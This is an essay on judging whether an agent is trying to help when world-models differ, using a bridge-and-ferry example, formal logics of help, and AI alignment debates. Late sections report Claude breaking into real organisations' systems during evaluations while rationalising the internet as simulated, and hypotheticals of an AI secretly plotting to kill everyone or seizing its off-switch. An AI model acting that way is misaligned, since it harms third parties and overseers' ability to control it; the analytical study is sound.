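# How to tell whether one agent is trying to help another when their world-models differ

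## What is the question, and why do different world-models make it hard?

To try to help someone is to act with the aim of making things go better for that person. Whether the act succeeds depends on what the world is like, and someone trying to help may be wrong about that. A well-meaning friend can fetch the wrong medicine, and someone with a grudge can send an enemy down a road that happens to be the quickest way into town. An observer who sees only the act and its outcome may misjudge the intention in both cases. The question is what evidence would distinguish an agent that is trying to help but has its facts wrong from one that is trying to do harm.

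Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have all worked on parts of this problem using slightly different terms, so it is useful to define a few here. An *agent* is anything that chooses its actions based on some picture of the world: a person, a chimpanzee, a computer program. The *helper* is the agent whose motive is in question, and it keeps that name even while nobody knows whether it is helping. The *recipient* is the agent it may be helping. A *hinderer* is an agent trying to make the recipient fail. The *observer* is whoever wants to work out the helper's motive.

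### The bridge and the ferry

A traveller wants to get home and can cross the river by bridge or by ferry. The bridge is fast, and taking it is worth 10 to her if it is standing and 0 if it is down. The ferry is slow but certain, and worth 6. She thinks the bridge has a 0.9 chance of standing. A man at the roadside thinks the chance is 0.1. He diverts her to the ferry.

The numbers 10, 6 and 0 are *utilities*, which measure how good each outcome is for her. The 0.9 and 0.1 are *beliefs*, expressed here as probabilities that the bridge stands, from 0 (certainty that it does not) to 1 (certainty that it does). Each belief is one entry in a larger *world-model*, an agent's picture of what exists, what state it is in and what actions lead to. None of this requires conscious thought. A route-planning program has a belief about the bridge, in this minimal sense, if it chooses routes using a probability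 that the bridge is passable.

*Expected utility* is the average of the utilities, weighted by somebody's probabilities. By the traveller's beliefs, the bridge is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the diversion to the ferry takes her from 9 down to 6. By the man's beliefs, the bridge is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so the same diversion takes her from 1 up to 6. They can disagree only about the probabilities, and still agree that getting home fast is worth 10 to her and the ferry 6, and both want her to have the better option. The bridge and the ferry are worth the same if the probability that the bridge gets her home fast is 0.6, which is lower than her estimate and higher than his.

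Neither calculation gives what actually happens to her. If the bridge is standing, the man leaves her 4 worse off, because she gets 6 instead of 10. If it is down, he leaves her 6 better off.

An *intention* is what an agent acts in order to bring about, as opposed to the side effects it only foresees. On the kindest reading, the man intends to get her home by the route that works. But a hinderer in his place who shared her confidence in the bridge would compare 9 with 6, see that the ferry is worse for her, and divert her to the ferry. The act and the result would be the same, so an observer would have to know something about what the man believed to infer his motive from the diversion.

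A common definition does not solve this problem. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, describe an approach on which an agent intends to help another if it chooses actions that increase the other's expected utility, and intends to hinder if it acts to decrease it. In the roadside example, this definition gives two answers, because whether her expected utility went up or down depends on whether it is calculated from her beliefs or his.

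The man also has to consider what the woman believes about the bridge. He uses her 0.9 to predict that she will head for it if left alone, and his own 0.1 to judge what she will find there. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (2021), a paper on how people help by pointing, models the pointer the same way, using the receiver's beliefs to predict what the receiver will do and the pointer's own beliefs to evaluate it. A helper's world-model therefore has to include a model of the recipient's world-model, which can also be wrong. If the man had thought she already doubted the bridge, he would have expected her to take the ferry unprompted and seen no reason to step in.

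### Motive, competence and effect

The everyday word "helping" conflates three things that don't always go together. They are the helper's motive (what it is trying to do for the recipient), its competence (what it knows and how well it can carry out its decisions), and its effect (the difference it actually made).

Wu and colleagues separate motive from effect with the example of a young child who means to help with the grocery shopping but slows the parent down. Finding the effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened had the child stayed at home. To see whether people judge both motive and effect, the researchers showed participants short animations in which a red figure tries to reach a star before time runs out, while a blue figure moves boxes into or out of its way. Separate groups of 50 rated what blue was trying to do, whether red would have succeeded without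 blue, and how responsible blue was for the outcome. In one animation, red reached the star even though blue was trying to stop it, and participants gave blue little credit.

Across all 30 animations, ratings of intention alone predicted the responsibility ratings well, with a correlation of 0.90. Ratings of the difference blue made did worse (0.68), and the two together did only slightly better than intention alone (0.93). In a second experiment, where the figures also reasoned about each other, the difference made predicted responsibility slightly better than intention did (0.86 against 0.83), and the two together again did best. People seem to keep track of both, and how much weight each gets depends on the case.

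In *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, Bottazzi and Troquard build the same separation into a formal logic. They use one symbol for "agent *i* brings it about that φ" and another for "agent *i* tries to bring it about that φ", where φ is any state of affairs. Bringing φ about implies that φ is true, but trying to bring it about does not. They deliberately leave out any rule for inferring that an agent who brought φ about was trying to, since people can bring things about by mistake.

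Competence is easier to overlook because it sits between the other two. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Paul Christiano, 2018) is the best-known statement of the point in AI research. Christiano calls an AI system aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants, and compares it to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible. Such an assistant can still misunderstand an instruction or miss a bad side effect. Teaching the assistant more would improve their work, but would not make them more aligned. Christiano allows that this distinction breaks down when competence is very low. If an assistant cannot even recognise the person it works for, it may be meaningless to ask whether the two are aligned.

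Knowledge is only part of competence. A man who knows that the bridge is sound, and wants the traveller to take it, can still point the wrong way. But knowledge is the part that world-models affect, and when good motives lead to bad effects without anyone noticing, the cause is most often a false belief, because a false belief feels true to the person who holds it.

A bad result can also come from bad luck, so it proves neither bad intent nor a false belief. Suppose the man's 0.1 is exactly right, and one in ten bridges in this condition is still standing. Then one time in ten the diversion leaves the traveller 4 worse off, though the man meant well and judged the odds correctly.

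### How world-models can differ

Much of the formal work on recognising help sets all of this aside. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) modelled how people watching two figures in a maze decide whether one is helping the other. They described each figure's planning as a Markov decision problem, a standard model of choice over time. It has a set of possible world states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that scores states and actions (plus a discount on later rewards). They told their 20 participants that the figures had complete knowledge of the maze. Their model also assumed that every agent knew the true transition function, which they called a simplification of a more realistic picture in which agents have partial or false knowledge. Without that assumption, two agents' world-models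 can differ in several ways.

**The state of the world.** The traveller and the man agree on what a bridge is and on what happens to people who try to cross a fallen one, but they disagree about whether this bridge has fallen. *MindHelper* (2026), a set of test tasks for household robots, includes a similar case. A man called David looks for an apple in the wrong place because he has an outdated belief about where it is, and the robot has to notice this and fetch the apple from the refrigerator. Mistakes about what the recipient wants also belong here, because her tastes are facts about the world. If the ferry makes her violently ill, the man's 6 is wrong, even if his information about the bridge is good.

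**How actions work.** In a variant of the example, the crossing is a drawbridge with its span up and a lever beside the road. She believes the lever lowers the span. He believes it releases the counterweight and drops the whole bridge into the river, so he pulls her hand away. They agree about everything in view but disagree about the transition function, which here is what happens when someone pulls the lever. To anyone who shares her belief about the lever, he appears to be stopping her from getting home.

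People misunderstand how things work in systematic ways. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite a classic finding that people's judgements about moving projectiles are closer to Aristotelian physics than to Newton's, because people underrate inertia. In their own study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. They used tasks whose goal they already knew, and estimated from the players' moves what the players expected the controls to do. The estimated physics explained the moves better than the game's real physics did, so moves that look clumsy can be close to sensible given how the player thinks the game works.

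This sort of difference can arise without a conflict of aims. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies two agents that have the same reward function and disagree only about transition probabilities. The better-informed agent still does best by planning around the other's mistakes, and the gain can be large when the two models are very different.

There is no sharp line between a mistake about the state and a mistake about how actions work. What the lever does depends on whether its cable is intact, and the cable is part of the state. In practice, a mistake about how actions work affects more decisions. A false belief about how levers work affects decisions wherever there is a lever, not just those about one bridge.

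**Which concepts carve up the world.** The man's 0.1 and the traveller's 0.9 are answers to the same question, but some pairs of agents cannot share a question. If the man were replaced by a machine whose world-model contained only the positions and movements of particles, the machine might predict where every splinter of the bridge will be next week and still have no variable for "bridge", let alone for "home", which is what the traveller's utility is about. The set of concepts or variables in which an agent expresses its world-model is its *ontology*. When two agents' ontologies differ, they disagree about what the possible states are, before any question of which state is the real one.

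The arithmetic from the roadside example then cannot be applied. To tell whether the machine thinks it has raised her expected utility from 1 to 6, somebody must first find a translation between its variables and hers, and there may be several rough translations or none. Better information does not solve this by itself. A report that the bridge is standing would correct the man's belief, but the machine's model cannot represent that fact.

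Milder versions of this occur between people. For example, a doctor may follow a patient's blood counts while the patient cares about feeling like herself again. The differences can combine, so an agent with unfamiliar concepts may also be wrong about the state of the world and what its actions do.

### Who needs an answer

When people judge each other's motives, they have to allow for false beliefs. In a story that psychologists often use, a woman called Grace puts white powder into a friend's coffee during a visit to a chemical plant. *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* varies whether Grace believes the powder is sugar or poison and whether the friend dies, which gives four cases. These include accidental harm (she believes it is sugar, but it is poison) and attempted harm (she believes it is poison, but it is sugar). Readers can judge Grace's motives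 because the text states what she believes, information that real observers seldom have.

Researchers who study infants and animals cannot ask their subjects what they believed. When one animal opens a box and another takes the food inside, the first may have been helping, or it may just have wanted the box open. Children, from their second year, hand people objects they can't reach. *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra, 2023) describes a continuing dispute over whether they do this out of concern for the other person, a liking for seeing goals completed, or a general wish to interact with people.

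People who build and audit AI systems now face this question in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that versions of the company's AI model, Claude, had broken into the computer systems of three real organisations during tests. Claude's instructions had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but by mistake it did have access. Anthropic attributed the break-ins largely to this false belief, and wrote that the line between an aligned action and a harmful one depends on the model's understanding of its situation.

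In September Anthropic withdrew that reading. A longer investigation found that Claude had been reckless in pursuing the task, and that its reasoning had leaned towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence against it. The investigators found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond the exercise, so it was not a hinderer. But it was not simply misinformed either, because the task it was trying to finish seems to have distorted its account of where it was. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written about them.

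## What is helping, and what does trying to help add to it?

A definition of helping has to settle whether the word describes an effect, a motive or both. Bottazzi and Troquard quote an encyclopedia of social psychology that defines helping by its effect alone, as giving aid or benefit to another person, whatever the helper's motivation. By that definition, the man at the roadside helps the traveller if the bridge is down, but not if it is standing. Philosophers have often asked whether helping is a duty, but have written little about what it is. One exception is Tuomela's *Cooperation* (2000), where the definition depends on what both people have in mind.

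### Intention and acceptance

Tuomela treats helping as a lopsided form of cooperation, as when someone with free hands offers to take a few bags from someone loaded with them. On his definition, this is help if the helper intends to contribute to the recipient's achieving a goal and carries out that intention, and if the recipient accepts the contribution. The recipient must also have acquired the goal autonomously. Otherwise, a blackmailer who forces a clerk to steal a file and then holds the door for her would be helping her.

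Tuomela himself thought this too strong, and Bottazzi and Troquard give cases that show why. Acceptance is the easier condition to drop. Someone can help a neighbour by filling her empty fuel tank before she sets off, and she need never find out. Help can even go against the recipient's wishes. In an example from Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues, a mother puts a hat and scarf on a child who is impatient to play in the snow.

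The cases against the intention condition are more mixed. It is unclear whether the impulse that leads toddlers to hand people things amounts to an intention. In football, a shot can bounce off a defender into the defender's own net, so the defender helps the attacker score while trying to prevent it. Chisholm and Zimmerman (1996), in *On The Logic of Intentional Help*, also allow for unintentional help. They hold that if Jones helps Robinson to do something, Robinson must know what he is doing, whether or not Jones does.

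The football case is good evidence that people use "help" for unintended effects, but nobody would say the defender was trying to help the attacker. So Tuomela's intention condition can be wrong about helping and still right about trying to help. Neither requires acceptance, since people can try to help someone who has told them not to.

### The father and the spoon

Bottazzi and Troquard's own account is one-sided: the recipient need not accept the help or know about it. What matters on the recipient's side is an attempt to do something. In their logic, E_a γ stands for "agent a brings it about that γ" and A_a γ for "a tries to bring it about that γ", alongside the usual signs for "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). With a as the helper and b as the recipient, successful help is:

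[a:b]γ = E_a(A_b γ → γ) ∧ A_b γ

In words, a brings it about that, if b tries to bring about γ, then γ is true; and b does try. Whatever an agent brings about is true, so E_a(A_b γ → γ) gives A_b γ → γ. Since b tries, γ follows.

Their main example comes from the logician Dag Elgesem, whose one-year-old son was learning to eat with a spoon and sometimes missed his mouth. Elgesem watched him throughout the meal, ready to put the food in the boy's mouth himself. Let γ be "the boy has food in his mouth". The boy is trying, so A_b γ is true. The father makes sure that if the boy tries, the food gets there, so E_a(A_b γ → γ) is also true.

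Elgesem used the boy in this story to question the common view that an agent brings something about only if it would not, or might not, have happened otherwise. The food was going to end up in the boy's mouth whatever he did, but when he got it there with the spoon, it seems right to say that he brought it about. Bottazzi and Troquard compare this to the philosopher John Martin Fischer's example of a faulty car that goes right whether the driver steers right or left. A driver who steers right is guiding the car, even though it could not have gone anywhere else.

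Bottazzi and Troquard say the father helps with every spoonful, including the ones the boy manages alone. If his effect is the difference he made, he had no effect on those. But he provided a guarantee by being ready to step in, and they take this readiness to be the core of helping. Similarly, they say that a man who reaches for his keys as his partner tries to open the door has helped her, even if she finds her own keys first.

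But the guarantee can't be trivial. Suppose a manager takes credit for ensuring that whatever the staff finish gets finished, written E_a(E_b γ → γ). E_b γ → γ is true by logic alone, and one of the axioms is that no agent brings about a logical truth. Bottazzi and Troquard call this "faked assistance" and prove that nobody can successfully provide it, though their axioms allow an agent to try.

Hindering can take nearly the same form. In another of their examples, a driver in heavy traffic tries to move into the left lane, and the driver already there speeds up just enough to keep him out. If γ is "his car is in the left lane", the formula is E_a(A_b γ → ¬γ) ∧ A_b γ, which differs from the father's formula only by a "not". The father and the blocking driver both watch for an attempt and respond to it, and neither forces the other person to want anything.

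### When the helper fails, or misreads the recipient

To cover helpers who may fail, Bottazzi and Troquard replace E_a with A_a and call the result tentative help:

A_a(A_b γ → γ) ∧ A_b γ

With this change, γ no longer follows. They illustrate this with a light that comes on when somebody presses button 1 together with button 2 or button 3. The recipient wants the light on and presses button 3. A helper standing next to button 1 can press it, but one who has to stand back and throw juggling balls at it may miss.

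The misinformed man at the roadside gives tentative help. Let γ be the statement that the traveller gets home by the fastest route open to her. If the bridge is standing, his diversion makes γ false, so he has not helped her, but A_a(A_b γ → γ) can still be true of him. For a hinderer in his place, A_a(A_b γ → ¬γ) is true. The logic can express this difference exactly, but it has no rule an observer could use to work out which formula applies.

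The formula has a possible loophole. In classical logic, "if she tries, she gets home" is equivalent to "either she doesn't try or she gets home". A man could make that true by persuading her never to try to go home again, but he would not be trying to help her get there. Bottazzi and Troquard avoid this result by leaving out the rule that an agent who tries to bring about one thing also tries to bring about every "either … or" that contains it. In their parallel example for bringing about, someone who posts a letter has not thereby brought it about that the letter is either in the post or in the fire.

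Helpers can also be wrong about what the recipient is trying to do. Bottazzi and Troquard describe a Norwegian television advertisement for a chocolate bar in which a man finishes a run on a mountain road and stretches with his hands against his sports car, which is parked near a cliff. A passing truck driver thinks he is trying to push the car over the edge, so the driver stops and pushes it over for him.

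For cases like this they add an operator Bel, where Bel_a φ means that a believes φ. They put the attempt that the helper believes in where the real attempt was:

E_a(Bel_a A_b γ → γ) ∧ Bel_a A_b γ

The driver brings it about that, if he believes the jogger is trying to get the car over the cliff, the car goes over; and he does believe it. Bottazzi and Troquard call this subjective help. The formula still guarantees γ, and the car does indeed go over, but γ is not something the jogger wanted. The driver's motive is kind and he carries out his plan perfectly. All the harm comes from one false belief. (Experiments in which toddlers help an adult often work the same way, because the adult may only be pretending to need help.)

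In their analysis of subjective help, Bottazzi and Troquard consider only beliefs about what the recipient is trying to do. The man at the roadside knows that the traveller is trying to get home, but he is wrong about the bridge. Their logic has no separate category for this kind of mistake. A helper who throws at the right button and misses fits the formula for tentative help, and so does one who hits the wrong button because of a false belief about the wiring.

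### Helping inside a group

Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, uses the same formula to explain how a group can do something together. On his account, a group brings something about when its subgroups successfully help each other towards it in a suitable pattern. The helper and the recipient can now be groups. When three people lift a piano, for example, each of them helps the other two. All three try, and each makes sure that if the other two try, the piano goes up. Troquard defines a group as trying when every member tries, though he admits that this is probably too simple.

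Troquard's reading of the operator A matters more for judging motives. He treats A_a γ as an outside observer's judgement that a is trying to bring about γ. Two observers who disagree about the man at the roadside will therefore write different formulas, and they will need evidence from outside the logic to find out which of them is right.

One of Troquard's examples shows how the operator for trying can distinguish malicious failures from other failures. In a running joke in the comic strip *Peanuts*, Lucy is supposed to hold a football steady while Charlie Brown runs up and kicks it, but she usually pulls it away at the last moment. In the strip of 16 November 1952, however, the kick fails because she holds the ball too tight. Troquard points out that Lucy's failures are not always malicious. Let k be "Charlie kicks the ball". E_Lucy(A_Charlie k → k) is false in both cases, because she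 fails to make sure that he kicks the ball if he tries, so it can't separate the two. But A_Lucy(A_Charlie k → k) is plausibly true when she grips the ball too hard, and false when she snatches it away.

People with a shared project can also help each other without aiming to. Salice and Satne (2020), in *Helping Others in Interaction*, imagine two colleagues, Alba and Simon, writing a paper together. Simon gets stuck on his part, and Alba fixes it because otherwise her own plan to write the paper with him would fail. She knows that this serves Simon's goal too, but that isn't why she does it. Salice and Satne call this indirect help, and compare Alba to someone who makes mayonnaise knowing it will mess up the kitchen. The cook makes the mess intentionally, in a sense, but without an intention to make it. If Alba also sympathises with Simon, or wants a good reputation in the department, she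 may form a further intention to contribute to his goal, and then her help is direct.

Only direct help counts as trying to help Simon. But as long as Alba's goal and Simon's coincide, an observer will see her do the same things whether or not she is trying to help him. The observer would see a difference if their goals diverged, for instance if Alba found that she could finish a better paper by removing Simon's part.

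### Giving weight to another's utility

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues start from how adults recognise help, and describe helping as a *second-order goal*, meaning a goal that refers to somebody else's goal. If one puppet wants the toy in a box, it has a first-order goal, and a puppet that opens the lid so that the first can get the toy has a second-order one. More exactly, the helper aims to increase the utility of the recipient's action, either by reducing the effort it takes or by increasing the reward it brings. Effort is usually easier for an observer to judge than reward. A longer walk nearly always takes more effort, but a second phone may be worth nothing to someone who only needs to make a call.

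Psychologists also describe this as adopting another's utility. In *Adopted Utility Calculus*, Powell (2022) proposes that infants' first idea of a social bond is based on how consistently one individual takes on another's goals and needs.

Ullman and colleagues wrote the idea as a utility function for the figures in their maze. In simplified notation, the value of an act to the helper is:

U_a = w × EU_b − c

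EU_b is the recipient's expected utility as the helper estimates it, c is what the helper gives up by acting, and w is the weight the helper gives to the recipient's utility. w is positive for a helper, negative for a hinderer, and zero for an agent that is indifferent to the recipient's utility.

Suppose the man at the roadside counts the effort of getting up to stop the traveller as a loss of 2. He thinks the diversion takes her from 1 to 6, a gain of 5, so he will get up if 5w is greater than 2, or w is above 0.4. A man with a w of 0.3 wishes her well but stays in his chair. A hinderer who shares her confidence in the bridge thinks the diversion takes her from 9 to 6, so he will get up only if his w is below about −0.67. An observer who sees the diversion can therefore conclude that w is above 0.4 if the man has the first set of beliefs about the diversion, and below about −0.67 if he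 has the second. As Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues note, people can use such trade-offs to judge how much someone cares. A helper who goes to great trouble for a tiny benefit to another person probably values that person highly.

An agent can also get in someone's way without a negative w. If two agents want the same object, each may lower the other's chances just by going for it. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues contrast this with spite, where the goal is to lower the other's utility. A runner who trips a rival only to win the race falls between the two. The runner is still a hinderer, because they are trying to make the rival fail.

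Adults may understand help in terms of utility, but infants might use a simpler concept. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues suggest two possibilities. One is *enabling*, where helping means making it possible for the recipient to reach a goal they otherwise couldn't. An observer with this concept has to compare failure without the helper to success with the helper, but doesn't have to judge how much effort the recipient is spared. Under this concept, taking a few bags from someone who could have carried them all would not count as help.

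The other possibility is *joint action*, where two agents pursue a single shared goal with the least total effort. An observer who uses this concept does not have to think of one agent's goal as being about the other's, but loses track of whose goal it is. If the puppet that opened the box then took the toy for itself, the shared goal of getting the toy out would still have been met. One partner could even have reason to make the other work harder, if that reduced the total effort. It isn't clear which concept young children have. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) reports no sign of the utility concept in 12-month-olds, but some evidence of it in three-year-olds.

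Bottazzi and Troquard's formula is closest to enabling, because γ is either true or false and there are no degrees of help. The utility function allows for degrees, and it also includes the helper's beliefs about the world, because EU_b depends on them. If the man at the roadside learned that the bridge was sound, his estimate of EU_b would change, but his w could stay the same.

The utility function is also broader than the definition it formalises. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues limit their definition to cases where the helper acts on obstacles the recipient faces, excluding handing over objects, donating money and giving information. Their definition would therefore exclude warning someone about a fallen bridge, though that is plainly trying to help.

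### What trying to help requires

An agent can try to help without succeeding, without the recipient's acceptance, and even when the recipient isn't attempting anything. Whether it is trying to help depends on what is in its own mind. At a minimum, it must represent a goal of the recipient's, correctly or not, believe that its act will serve that goal, and act because of that belief. The truck driver in the advertisement meets all three conditions, and so does the man at the roadside on the kindest reading. The defender in the football match was not acting on any such belief.

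An agent can be trying to help without expecting to succeed, as long as it believes that its action improves the other's chances. A surgeon who attempts an operation with a one in ten chance of working doesn't believe that it will work, but does believe that the patient's chances are better with it than without it.

A hinderer, like a helper, needs to know what the recipient wants and what would serve it, to know what to prevent. But only a helper acts because it believes the act would serve the recipient's goal, since a hinderer takes that belief as a reason not to act. When Alba is thinking only of her own plan, her belief that she is serving Simon's goal is not a reason for what she does, and she would fix his part of the paper without that belief.

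Tuomela's intention condition seems to include all of these conditions, because people can hardly intend to contribute to a goal without having it in mind and expecting to contribute. The other accounts each drop at least one condition, mostly because they are about helping rather than trying to help. Bottazzi and Troquard's formula for successful help does not require the helper to represent the recipient's goal, though their subjective version restores this requirement through Bel. The joint-action concept replaces the recipient's goal with a shared one. Chisholm and Zimmerman do not require the belief, since their Jones may not know what he is doing. Salice and Satne do require it, because they define a helper as someone who contributes to another's goal while predicting that this will benefit the other. They do not require the helper to act because of this belief, so they can count indirect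 help as help.

Trying to help is always relative to some goal, and each formula in Bottazzi and Troquard's notation specifies a particular goal, γ. A card sharp may let a newcomer win the first few hands in order to take more money from him later. The card sharp is trying to help the newcomer win those hands, and he is also trying to ruin him. The utility function covers the whole evening. The card sharp expects the newcomer to end up worse off, so by that measure he isn't trying to help him.

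People disagree about whether help given for a reward is really help. *On the nature of help*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that it isn't, because help is voluntary and the helper expects no compensation. On this view, a butcher who serves a customer is working, not helping. Salice and Satne treat selfishness as a separate question. For them, Alba still directly helps Simon if she intends to contribute to his goal for the sake of her own reputation. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues assume that every helper gets some kind of reward, such as a relative's well-being, a returned favour or a better reputation.

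By the minimal conditions, whether a rewarded agent is trying to help depends on what the reward is for. Suppose the traveller's family has promised to pay the man at the roadside more the better her journey home turns out. He then has a reason to care about everything that affects her journey, and he diverts her because he believes the ferry is better for her. In the utility function, this payment increases w, just as affection would. He is trying to help her, at least for as long as the offer stands. Suppose instead that the ferry company pays him for every passenger he sends. This payment does not depend on how things go for her, so he would divert her whatever he believed about the bridge. He is not trying to help her, even if the bridge is down and the ferry is her only way home.

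## Can an agent be trying to help while it does harm by mistake?

An agent can do harm while trying to help, as the truck driver did by pushing the jogger's car off a cliff. People disagree about how large a mistake, and what kind, an agent can make and still count as trying to help. AI researchers have argued about this since 2018 because many of them want to define a well-designed AI system as one that is trying to help.

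### Apples and oranges

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano calls an AI aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants. He counts an AI as aligned if it goes out to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, even though the operator prefers oranges.

The example relies on a distinction from the philosophy of language between two readings of "it is trying to get what she wants." The *de dicto* reading (about what is said) is that the AI aims to get whatever she wants. The *de re* reading (about the thing) is that the AI is trying to get the particular thing she wants, which is oranges. The sentence is true de dicto and false de re for the AI with the apples. Christiano's definition uses the de dicto reading.

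If the bridge is standing, the two readings give different answers about whether the man at the roadside is trying to help. De dicto, he is trying to get the traveller home by the best route, but de re he is steering her away from it, because the best route is the bridge. On the de re reading, a flood that washed the bridge away in the night could turn him into someone who is trying to help her, without changing anything about him. That is a poor way to describe a motive, so the de dicto reading suits the question better. It also lets us predict what an agent will do when it learns of its mistake. An AI that wants to bring whatever the operator likes will switch from apples to oranges, while an AI that just wants to buy apples will keep buying them.

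Under this definition, an aligned AI can misunderstand instructions and overlook side effects. It can also notice a side effect without realising that the operator would mind it, make moral and psychological errors, and even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Other writers use the word more broadly. LaCroix (2026), for example, analyses alignment as a relationship between a principal and an agent acting on the principal's behalf, and counts both mismatched objectives and asymmetric information as sources of misalignment. In that sense, the man and the traveller could be misaligned just because they know different things about the bridge.

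Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI. The behaviour its training rewarded is an unreliable guide. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but it would be wrong to say that this is what people are trying to do. Christiano's exception for very weak systems would cover a program that recognises handwritten digits, for example, which is useful but isn't trying to help anyone. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) note that no theory of intention for AI agents is universally accepted, and propose a formal one based on an agent's reasons for its decision. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with definitions that infer a system's goals from its behaviour.

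Christiano thinks "what the operator wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying". AI researchers later distinguished four things an aligned AI might do: intend to do what the person wants it to do, actually do it, intend to achieve the person's true goal, or actually achieve that goal. For example, suppose the bridge is standing and the traveller asks the way to it. One guide thinks the bridge is probably down but points her to it anyway, because she asked and he doesn't care whether she gets home. The man at the roadside also thinks the bridge is probably down, and he diverts her.

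| | Indifferent guide | Man at the roadside |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to do what she wants him to do | Yes | No |
| Does what she wants him to do | Yes | No |
| Intends to serve her true goal | No | Yes |
| Serves her true goal | Yes | No |

Christiano's wording is closest to the first row, which would make the indifferent guide aligned. But Christiano later explained that by "wants" he meant some idealised version of a person's wants, which is closer to the third row. Someone could also merge the two rows by supposing that she wants a guide to work out her true goal and serve it. Trying to help, as opposed to obeying, belongs in the third row.

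### How much can a good motive excuse?

Wei Dai, a researcher who discussed the definition with Christiano online, asked how bad an AI's errors about its user's values could get before it stopped counting as trying to do what the user wants. Christiano had no formal answer, but gave two examples. An AI might run simulations so detailed that the simulated people suffer, without noticing that its user would object. Christiano considers this a moral error by an aligned AI. Another AI might secretly plot to kill everyone because it is still too weak to do so openly. It keeps the plot secret because it knows that people don't want to be killed, so it is not aligned.

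Christiano accepted that an AI could, in principle, kill everyone by mistake while trying to do what people want, and thought that any sensible definition of trying to help would have to allow this. Otherwise, no agent could meet the definition without knowing every relevant fact.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that this makes the definition too weak to deal with the most urgent part of the problem. An AI could be extremely good at planning but much worse at working out what its user wants or what kind of world it is in. It could then mean to help but make a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for the user.

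Kosoy also doubts that there is a clear line between such mistakes and bad motives. In one example, an AI called Alpha considers the hypothesis that it is living in a simulation run by a malicious agent, Beta. The simulation would match the real world until Alpha faced an irreversible step, which the simulated user would approve of. If Alpha believes the hypothesis, it may take that step even though it is disastrous for its real user. It is hard to say whether Alpha has a good motive and a false belief, or has become Beta's tool.

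Rohin Shah, who had defended Christiano's approach, replied that if Alpha could predict that the user would say no, it would be hard to call Alpha aligned. Kosoy answered that Alpha might be unable to predict this, because it would be using a model of the wrong world. Shah also thought that such scenarios were less likely to cause a disaster than an AI with the wrong goal. This disagreement is more about priorities than about what "trying" means.

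Another of Kosoy's arguments bears more directly on motive. It concerns a program that has a variable defined as whatever the user truly wants, and that always chooses the action it expects to score best on that variable. De dicto, the program's motive is perfect by definition, and any harm it does comes from innocent mistakes about what the user wants. But Kosoy points out that unless somebody restricts what the program can believe about the variable, it could believe anything at all, even that the user truly wants to be set on fire.

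Shah describes Christiano's approach as dividing the work into motivation, making an AI that tries to do what people want, and then competence, making it good at doing so. Kosoy prefers to divide it into definition, specifying what the AI should achieve, and then optimisation, finding an algorithm that achieves it. In Kosoy's version, researchers design a way for the AI to learn from its user, write down assumptions about the world, and prove a *regret bound*. This is an upper limit on how much worse the AI does than the best possible policy, averaged over a chosen set of possible worlds. A low bound limits harm from mistakes as well as from bad motives.

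Shah objected that the proof's conclusion depends entirely on its assumptions, and Kosoy agreed that people would need knowledge from outside the mathematics, such as physics and cognitive science, to judge whether those assumptions are realistic. In Kosoy's approach, an AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score badly, so a proof that the AI scores well would indirectly rule this out. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* is sceptical that such indirect arguments can replace tackling the problem directly.

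Kosoy is right that a good motive does not make an agent safe, but Christiano did not define alignment as safety. A regret bound can show that a system is safe to run, but not that it is trying to help. The program with the perfect variable is more of a problem for Christiano, because it suggests that an agent can have "whatever she wants" as its goal and still lack a good motive. The agent's beliefs about what she wants must also be connected to the person herself.

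### The Boeing 737 MAX

Some people in AI safety have argued that an aligned system has already killed hundreds of people. Their example is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, part of the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. The MAX handled differently from earlier 737s when its nose was high, and Boeing wanted it to feel the same to pilots. When a sensor reading indicated that the angle between the wings and the oncoming air was too steep, MCAS adjusted the tail to bring the nose down.

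On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that one of the plane's two angle sensors was reading about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS used only one sensor per flight, and on this flight it used the bad one. The pilots, whose manuals did not describe MCAS, brought the nose back up more than 20 times, and each time MCAS pushed it down again. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Ethiopian investigators reported that one sensor had jumped to about 75 degrees while the other read about 15.

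The argument is that MCAS was trying to keep the aircraft from pitching up too far, as its designers intended, and that it killed people only because its data were wrong. On this view, it resembles the man at the roadside.

Counting the faulty sensor as part of the system changes where the fault lies, but it doesn't affect whether the system was trying to help. A short-sighted man who misreads a road sign and gives a stranger the wrong directions is still trying to help, even though his eyes are part of him. One could reply that the system including the sensor was not aligned, since it plainly did not do what its designers wanted, but this judges the system by its results.

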